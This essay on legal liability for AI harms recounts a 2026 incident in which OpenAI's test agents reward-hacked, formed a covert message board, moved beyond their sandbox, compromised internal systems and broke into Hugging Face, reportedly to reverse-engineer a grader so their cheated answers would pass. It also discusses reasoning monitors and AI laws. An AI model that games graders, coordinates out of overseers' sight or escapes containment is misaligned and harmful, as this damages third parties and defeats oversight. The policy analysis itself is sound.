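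In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described how this happened while it was training the models involved. One agent, meaning a model set up to use software tools over many steps, was asked to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a site with no way of setting it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both agents earned a reward, so training made such behaviour more likely.

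Tasks that cannot be solved as intended, like the second one, do disproportionate harm. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a solvable task, of which 400 succeed honestly and ten succeed by cheating. Cheats are then about 2.4% of the rewarded attempts. If a fault in the task makes honest success impossible, the same ten cheats are the only rewarded attempts, and the model learns only how to cheat from that task.

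OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but has difficulty catching them all at the scale of its training. It also points out that customers often want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to say which ones to punish. Its staff reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs. In one run, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system outside their task. They also passed notes to each other through channels nobody had set up for that purpose. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool.

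### A test with 198 unsolved tasks

The models brought these habits to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and the test's own creators suspected that some were impossible. During the test, agents turned a shared internal service into an improvised message board. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about

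(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely as any other to come up there.

To measure the most the agents could do, OpenAI had also let some of them work for much longer than its products allow, and had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out dangerous hacking. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype, trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

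Of these choices, running the test without the usual safeguards looks the most decisive. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but they suggest that OpenAI could have kept firm instructions to stay within bounds while switching off the filters, which would have blocked the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how firm they were.

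Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the incident at OpenAI's request and disagree with the company about the agents' aim. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it properly, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could make those answers look honest. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. If METR and Redwood are right, removing the impossible tasks might not have prevented the attack, because a check against cheating had also given the agents a reason to carry it out. The two groups looked at only one week, but they could read what the agents wrote as they worked, which is good evidence of the agents' aims.

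Different people may have made these choices. Whoever decided how long the agents could run may not have known which training tasks were broken, and each decision had a sensible purpose. But OpenAI has not said who decided what, and one research leader may have approved several of the decisions. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders the company to identify every employee involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it.

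### What staff knew before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff had several warnings. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Agents in the hacking test were using the board and moving through the internal network |
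| 5–6 July | Incident responders | The shared service showed signs of an administrator-level compromise |
| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Someone had attacked Hugging Face, which had announced it the day before |
| 20 July | Investigators | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible |

On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders took the compromised service offline. They rebuilt it and fixed some of its weaknesses, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

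OpenAI would probably have prevented the intrusion if it had stopped the test on 27 June and found out why the agents were communicating with each other. But the people on call seem to have had little guidance. OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and to clarify who may pause or end a test, which suggests the rules were unclear.

Resuming the tests on 7 July looks like the worse mistake, because the company had much more information by then. The on-call staff had known about the message board for more than a week. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of it, or did not see why it mattered. Nobody at the heater company ever put the facts together, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced a monitoring tool's alert to the hacking test. But their findings did not reach the people who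 could have acted on them.

The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its account of what its leaders knew deserves some caution, because their knowledge matters more than anyone else's under several legal tests.

### Applying the existing rules

Under *respondeat superior*, prosecutors need an employee who committed a crime in the course of the job. The test's designers committed no computer crime by intending the models to attack practice targets, and neither did the staff on call by deciding not to interrupt the test. The clearest evidence of a plan to break in is in the agents' written reasoning, but the rule attributes people's crimes to their company, and an AI agent is not an employee.

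A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), says in a civil suit that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The suit relies partly on a California law, AB 316, which stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). That should help people who sue AI developers, but it would not help a prosecutor much, because taking away a defence does not prove that anybody had a guilty mind.

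The collective knowledge doctrine makes a stronger case against OpenAI because it combines what different employees knew. By 6 July, OpenAI's staff knew between them that agents under test were communicating through an improvised channel, that some had reached the internet without permission, and that an important internal service had been thoroughly compromised. Together, this looks like knowledge of a serious risk, but nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Courts have also generally refused to combine employees' states of mind to establish a company's intent.

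The doctrine has worked best where the law required a company to do something. The Bank of New England had to report large cash withdrawals, and PG&E had to bring together data about its pipes. If employees together know all the facts that trigger such a duty, and nobody performs it, most of the crime is proved. Computer crime law instead mainly forbids deliberate acts. Pooled knowledge would matter far more if a statute required AI developers to keep models contained during tests.

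Britain's senior manager test would fail for a similar reason, even if the whole incident had taken place there. It requires a senior manager to have committed an offence. The basic hacking offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks was absent (*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, 2026). The staff on call were probably too junior to count as senior managers, and the leaders who might have counted say they had not grasped the danger.

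The answer could change if somebody died. Suppose British AI agents had got into a hospital's computers instead, and a patient had died because doctors could not see her records. A senior manager who let the tests resume could be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require intent, and the company would then be guilty too. Under the 2007 corporate manslaughter Act, a jury could also combine the failings of several senior managers. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company or the manager owed the patient a duty of care, which is harder to show for a stranger than for a railway passenger.

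Britain's failure-to-prevent offences do not cover hacking. Under a similar offence triggered by the intrusion itself, OpenAI's liability would depend on how it ran its tests, and the evidence on that is mixed. The company had cut the test off from direct internet access, and its monitoring tool detected the agents in June. But it had concentrated on monitoring the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, and did much less of this in research. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A better procedure was therefore technically possible, although OpenAI designed the new system after learning what to look for.

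### The problem of intent

The main American computer crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Mishcon de Reya thinks a human who did what the models did would probably have broken the Act. But nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's systems, or knew the models were doing so.

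In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this. One part of the Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The three lawyers argue that it could be reckless to test a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and an indirect link to the internet.

Recklessness is enough only for the damage, which weakens this argument. Prosecutors must still prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access. The section seems designed for a hacker who breaks in on purpose and damages something by accident, but OpenAI's staff did not mean to break in.

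The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove the difficulty either, because in each case a person had decided to reach the computers concerned. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris had written it to get into other people's computers. In a 2021 civil case against Porsche, the company had deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car, though it did not intend the damage the update caused.

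The opposing argument is that a company with enough warnings cannot claim ignorance. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of "knowingly" testing advanced models without adequate safeguards when he announced his civil suit in the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He has also said that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided finding it out, and a prosecutor might argue that this applies to a developer that kept testing after its models had repeatedly escaped.

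On the known facts, that argument falls short for the July intrusion. The staff on call investigated the alarm instead of avoiding it, but misjudged it. Knowing that a model might escape a test is also different from intending it to enter another company's systems.

The argument that developers can foresee such intrusions becomes stronger with every further incident. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That total does not show what the company knew in June, because several of the incidents came to light only after July. But a developer that repeated the same test today, with the same safeguards missing, would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. That developer might be reckless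 by any ordinary standard and still not have intended the access.

Prosecutors may eventually test the question. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the Act against people who use AI to break into computers. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion, and no prosecutor appears to have brought criminal charges over the Hugging Face incident by early December 2026.

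Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic said that it had told the models they had no internet access, but that a wrong setting had left them connected. One wrong setting is easier to trace to a person or team than a habit that developed over months of training. But a careless setting is not an intentional break-in either, so the intent requirement would probably protect both companies. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

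### Subpoenas, lawsuits and what OpenAI changed

State attorneys general have instead relied on civil law, which does not require them to prove a crime. The table lists their actions alongside OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | Legal action | OpenAI's response or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | | Stops the hacking test, then shuts down the research model |
| 3 August | Fifteen states ask OpenAI to preserve its records and halt the tests | |
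| Mid-August | | Says it will slow model development |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | |
| 26 August | | Publishes its report and announces wider monitoring |
| September | California opens an investigation | |
| 29 September | LASST sues | |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | Says it has notified 100 outside organisations |
| 2 November | Press reports a Delaware subpoena | |
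| 16 November | California sues | Says the suit singles it out |

OpenAI took its most drastic steps before any state had publicly threatened it. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that fifteen states wanted the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking. OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym two weeks earlier. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced slower development the week before Alabama's subpoena, so the subpoena cannot have caused the slowdown, though the states' letter might have contributed.

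Fear of the law could still have played a part from the beginning. According to Insurance Journal, somebody had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack, and OpenAI involved outside lawyers in its response. But the test was also breaking into OpenAI's own computers, which would have led any company to shut it down regardless of the law. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that on 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets.

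Publicity is also a plausible cause, and harder to rule out. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its models were to blame, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. By late August it was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributed the company's stricter safeguards to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. A company could be expected to say this, but it fits the dates better than an explanation based on subpoenas.

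Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that alarm and publicity mattered more than legal threats in the first weeks. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, according to Cohen and colleagues, and two of the three organisations it identified had not noticed the intrusions. Arlen predicts that liability will discourage companies from looking for their own offences. Anthropic did look, and announced what it found, but prosecution seemed unlikely at the time. It is unclear whether developers will be as forthcoming now that California has sued one of them.

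The new monitoring rules closely address what went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI says it now monitors models' written reasoning during training and tests of its most advanced models. The worst alerts reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it. It also gives the decision to particular staff, which a fine on the company would not do by itself.

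Legal pressure has probably done more to bring out information. California's complaint made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control. On 30 September, the day the state served its subpoena, OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations that its models had affected or might have affected, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Identifying and notifying 100 organisations takes more than a day, so the subpoena did not cause that work, but the investigation California had already opened may have sped it up. Compulsion has also had limits. California complains that OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

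Delaware's investigation became public too late to explain any of the changes up to September. It may matter mainly because the state has more to bargain with than a fine. In October 2025 the state's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring plan after a review of more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) said the state had secured action on safety. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported the new subpoena a year later.

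California's suit could cost OpenAI a lot, depending on how the court counts violations. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing. It wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million people misled, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. LASST is seeking only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, not money. OpenAI says LASST's suit is "completely without merit" and that California is singling it out over a problem every major developer faces.

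Political pressure makes the later changes even harder to attribute. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking about the breach. OpenAI and other developers also agreed with the White House on non-binding commitments, including stronger internal oversight and independent audits.

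The investigations may also make staff more careful about what they write down. Alabama ordered OpenAI to name every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety of its model testing and to hand over the related documents. Those records would show what managers knew, and might vindicate the people who warned them. But a company that expects such orders has a reason to prefer that engineers raise doubts in person rather than in writing. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise clients to record the risks, the containment measures and who approves each decision to test with fewer safeguards. Some of that paperwork will exist mainly to protect the company, like the "bulletproof documents" in South Korea. Even so, an executive who has to sign for such a test has more reason to ask what the on-call staff have been seeing.

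OpenAI has dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research, Duball reports. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its rules. In August the fifteen states had asked OpenAI to make sure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing. It is unclear whether what these employees did would count as protected whistleblowing.

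## Proposals for holding AI developers to account

No American criminal offence clearly fits the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though no one at OpenAI intended it. Several scholars have proposed new rules that would not depend on finding a guilty employee. Florida's attorney general is trying to apply existing rules to a shooting.

### Florida's murder investigation

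On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors later read the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and in April 2026 they opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

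ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors need a guilty human at OpenAI. They will struggle to find one, because aiding a crime generally requires wanting it to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, illustrates this with two cases. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, rewrote the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached customers on getting past its moderators. A jury convicted three of its officers, and two more pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

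OpenAI looks much more like FedEx, since it offers killers the same chatbot it offers everyone else. A prosecutor could answer that ChatGPT tailors its replies to each user, as Backpage's staff did. But software did the tailoring, and it could have done so without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

In its subpoena, the state asks for OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence and for charts of its management on three dates. These documents could show that OpenAI was careless about threats, but carelessness is far short of wanting a murder to succeed. In September, Uthmeier said his office was still asking how much executives had known and how involved they were (WLRN, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026).

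He also called for a law that would make companies liable if an AI product they own, control or distribute was involved in a crime. Companies with "practical control" over the product's training or safety settings would also be liable. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida. Uthmeier's office did not release the proposal's full text, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it is unclear whether a careful company would have a defence. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

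Florida's civil case could produce results sooner. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking remedies that include up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as undecided.

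An injunction has the great advantage of not requiring proof of a guilty mind. But someone would have to decide which guardrails are good enough, and a county judge is badly placed to do that alone. Even with an expert monitor, Judge Alsup could not get PG&E to clear the trees near its power lines.

### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would remove Florida's main difficulty by letting an AI system's conduct count as the company's own. *Employed Algorithms* proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it.

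An algorithm still has no guilty mind to attribute to a company. Diamantis (2019) therefore imagines a company that behaves in the same way through human staff, and attributes that company's state of mind to the real one. If 700 human testers had broken into Hugging Face, a jury would readily conclude that they meant to do it. Under this proposal, it would attribute the same intent to OpenAI for the actions of its 700 agents.

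The best argument for this is consistency. Companies answer for their employees because they control them and profit from their work, and Diamantis, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, points out that both reasons apply equally well to software. A company that can avoid prosecution by replacing staff with software has a bad reason to replace them. In one of his examples, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The prosecutor reportedly did not charge Uber because no single employee had the state of mind that manslaughter requires, as he told Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*. (The example is not perfect, because prosecutors did charge the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.)

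The rule would make careful and careless developers equally guilty, since *respondeat superior* ignores how well a company supervised its staff. It may also attribute intent to developers who had none. A person who breaks into a computer usually means to, so it is fair to infer intent from the break-in. When an AI agent breaks in, the developer may only have failed to notice that training was rewarding the wrong thing, which might be reckless but is not intentional.

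It is also unclear whether the July agents were acting for OpenAI's benefit, as the rule requires. OpenAI wanted an accurate test of their abilities, and they spoiled it by cheating. American courts interpret this requirement broadly, so prosecutors might still meet it.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who once advised on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, would rather create a new offence. Under his proposal in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, so a test like the one in July would count. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

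The offence suits AI development especially well because the work is spread across many teams. Prosecutors would not have to show which team made the decisive mistake, or that any one person knew enough to be guilty. If the training, testing and security teams had each acted sensibly but nobody had checked how their choices interacted, the company would have to explain why. It would also have to produce the evidence, which is sensible because it holds the logs. Slabe wants such a prosecution to be a public trial of the company's safeguards.

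Slabe models the offence on Britain's crime of failing to prevent fraud, but leaves out the requirement to prove that somebody committed a specific crime. Because British prosecutors must prove fraud, a company knows which crime its procedures are meant to stop. Slabe's offence starts from harm instead, and an AI system used by millions of people can cause harm in more ways than any company could list. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on the defence, and on what a court thinks is reasonable.

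If Parliament or Congress set the threshold high enough to exclude trivial harm, the law might also exclude the July intrusion, whose damage Slabe himself describes as contained. Companies would then face prosecution after a disaster, but not after earlier near misses that could have alerted them to the danger.

Slabe expects few convictions and says his proposal is meant to change how the industry behaves. Supporters of Britain's corporate manslaughter Act also hoped it would change companies' behaviour, but there is little sign that it did so on the railways or tramways. Slabe's proposal should do better in one respect, because prosecutors would not have to prove that senior managers were at fault.

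### How many harms would go unanswered?

Martin Petrin, a corporate law professor in Canada, doubts that the law needs much change. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), he argues that harm by an AI system can usually be traced to a company's failings in design, training, testing, warnings or supervision. He calls true gaps in accountability "possible but likely rare". He therefore argues that courts should ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care, instead of looking for one person's mistake.

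The strongest support for this view is that judges already do something like it. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. In a case where parents alleged that a chatbot had led their child to suicide, an American court held that its makers owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk. The parties later settled. Another court ruled for OpenAI in a case over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. The judges did not need to decide in any of these cases whether the AI itself had done wrong.

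All three cases were civil, however. Petrin identifies two remaining gaps: harm that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen, and offences that require intent or knowledge that no human had. The second gap may be narrow in civil law, where a victim can usually claim negligence instead, but it is very wide in criminal law, and the July intrusion falls into it. Prosecutors will often have nobody to charge, even though Petrin is probably right that victims of AI will usually be able to sue someone.

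He also expects managers' own mistakes to matter less as AI makes more decisions. Directors and officers would become stewards who answer for the company's systems and controls. They would have to treat lawsuits lost by other companies as warnings. This has some appeal for AI developers, because an executive may be unable to know what a model has learned but can ask who is monitoring it.

Petrin thinks personal liability may fade away altogether. The danger is that fines on the company would then be the main threat, and the deterrence trap limits how well they can deter.

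### Charging small accidents for large risks

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to use civil damages instead of criminal law. He would hold developers of frontier AI strictly liable for harm their systems cause, just as owners of wild animals must pay for injuries the animals cause, however careful the owners were. Victims would not need to prove negligence, so courts would not have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

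Ordinary damages cannot deal with a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave no courts to award them. Weil would deal with this through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. The same flaw has a one in ten chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer bear the whole risk in advance, a court dealing with the smaller accident would have to add

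$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

to the compensation. No insurer would cover the full disaster and no developer could pay for it, but a large developer could pay $10 billion.

This is the only one of these proposals designed specifically for catastrophes. Its great weakness is that somebody has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the defence persuaded the jury that the true figure was one in a million, the award would fall to $100 million, and sensible experts' estimates differ by at least that much. The first award would also be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Under this method, a developer would also pay nothing for a flaw that caused a disaster without first causing a smaller accident.

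Petrin objects to strict liability for all AI because the risks vary so much between uses. This objection applies less to Weil, who is concerned with the most advanced models. Slabe accepts strict liability in civil law but would keep it out of serious criminal law, because convicting a company that did everything right would make convictions mean less.

### Naming the executive in advance

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Each bank gives regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped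 that requirement before it took effect.

An AI developer could similarly be required to name one executive responsible for keeping models contained during tests. This would help with the problem of many teams sharing one penalty, because the executive would have both a reason and the authority to check how the teams' work fits together. It would also have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff had little guidance about who could stop the test.

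The closest banking precedent followed a software failure at the British bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later the Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. He was responsible for that supervision, although he had not written the faulty software.

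Regulators have punished few senior managers in this way. The best-known fine, £642,430 in 2018, was against the chief executive of Barclays for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, not for how he ran his part of the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime favourably in 2020, and the great majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But banks have a reason to praise a rule to the regulator that enforces it, and a survey cannot show how they would have behaved without it. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, which suggests that much of the effort had gone into paperwork.

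An executive responsible for containing AI models would have much less guidance than a bank's named managers, who can consult a long rulebook. The executive might be blamed for a danger that nobody in the industry had recognised.

### What the new AI laws threaten

Legislators have so far preferred modest civil penalties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission fine makers of general-purpose models a share of their worldwide turnover if they break the rules intentionally or negligently.

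The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of an imaginary developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

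The developer would take about 26 minutes to earn enough to pay California's maximum fine. The fine is even smaller relative to a company's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in a share sale in October 2025, which is 500,000 times that fine.

Suppose the developer could save $100 million by skipping a few weeks of safety tests and releasing a model early. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. The European fine could reach $600 million, so it would outweigh the saving if the chance of paying exceeded

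100 ÷ 600 ≈ 17%

That is at least conceivable for a regulator that watches only a few large developers.

The American laws may still be useful because they force companies to disclose information, but their disclosure requirements have gaps. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident.

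### What would count as reasonable?

Slabe's defence, Petrin's objective standard and the duty on British bank managers all require someone to decide which precautions are reasonable. Courts usually begin with what other companies do. This is a poor guide when the whole industry is making the same mistake, as British tramways were before the Croydon crash. It is a worse guide for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies do the work and their methods change with each model.

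Judges can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that sets were cheap and that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Japan's Supreme Court, by contrast, acquitted the former presidents of JR West partly because most railways had not fitted automatic train stops on curves.

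The tugboat approach works when a known device would have prevented a known danger. With AI, developers sometimes invent the device only after the danger becomes clear, as OpenAI did with its new monitoring after the July attack. A jury that has just heard how the attack happened will find it hard to remember that the company didn't have that information beforehand.

A court could more reliably judge how a company responded to its own warnings. Just Security describes two trials in which this question was central. In Indiana, a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three deaths in a burning Pinto, although prosecutors argued that its executives knew about the fuel tank's design flaw. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been involved in about thirty earlier incidents, and she had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train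 them. A jury could judge that record without expertise in dog training. It could equally well judge a developer that discovered its agents using an unauthorised message board and resumed the test ten days later without finding out why.

The other firm basis for liability is what the company promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so a court can compare their conduct with it. But a developer that expects this has a reason to promise as little as possible. Regulators could prevent that by setting minimum requirements, updated every year, such as monitoring every test in which the usual safeguards are off. A company that met the requirements could still be liable if it ignored a specific warning.

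### Who would keep looking for trouble?

Developers find most of their models' misbehaviour themselves, so a law that makes them stop looking could do more harm than good. Florida's injunction request shows why they might stop. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the request relies partly on incidents OpenAI had disclosed itself, including the Hugging Face attack. The request also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those examined so far are not known to have hurt anyone, but the number would sound alarming to a judge.

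Diamantis's rule would create the strongest disincentive to record incidents. Courts would infer a company's state of mind from its patterns of behaviour, so a developer that records every incident would give prosecutors evidence that a developer with poor records would not.

Strict liability has a milder version of the same problem. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent it, and victims do not have to prove fault, so they do not need its internal documents. But they still need to know who harmed them. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so telling them created two possible claimants. Weil's punitive damages would make the problem worse, because the most persuasive evidence that a model might cause a catastrophe would come from its developer's own tests.

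Slabe's defence would instead encourage companies to look for dangers, since a company that never looked could hardly prove due diligence. A developer would be legally safest looking for problems it knows how to fix. Finding one it cannot fix is riskier, because a prosecutor would ask why it carried on. Some developers ought to stop when they find such a problem, and others would avoid running a test that might reveal one.

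Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that report incidents promptly. Under American law, people who sue for damages after an air crash already cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents could keep a developer's report out of court but let prosecutors gather their own evidence. It should not protect a company that repeatedly reports the same fault without fixing it.

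### Losses larger than the company

None of these penalties could match the worst losses. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and one of its models has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, because it can lose only what it is worth. It would spend $500 million a year to remove the danger but not $5 billion, even though the world would gain in both cases.

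This limit applies to criminal fines, ordinary damages and the European Union's 3%. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but insurers can go bankrupt too. Prison is a serious threat to an executive whatever the company is worth, but an executive who faces ten years for an accident that kills a hundred people has little more to fear from one that kills a million.

Weil's method avoids the limit by collecting the money early, but it works only if juries can estimate the risk and judges will allow the awards. The alternative is to stop a dangerous activity before it causes a disaster. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX without having to prove anyone's guilt, but only after two crashes. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But the AI Act is aimed mainly at models that companies put on the market, and the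 model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
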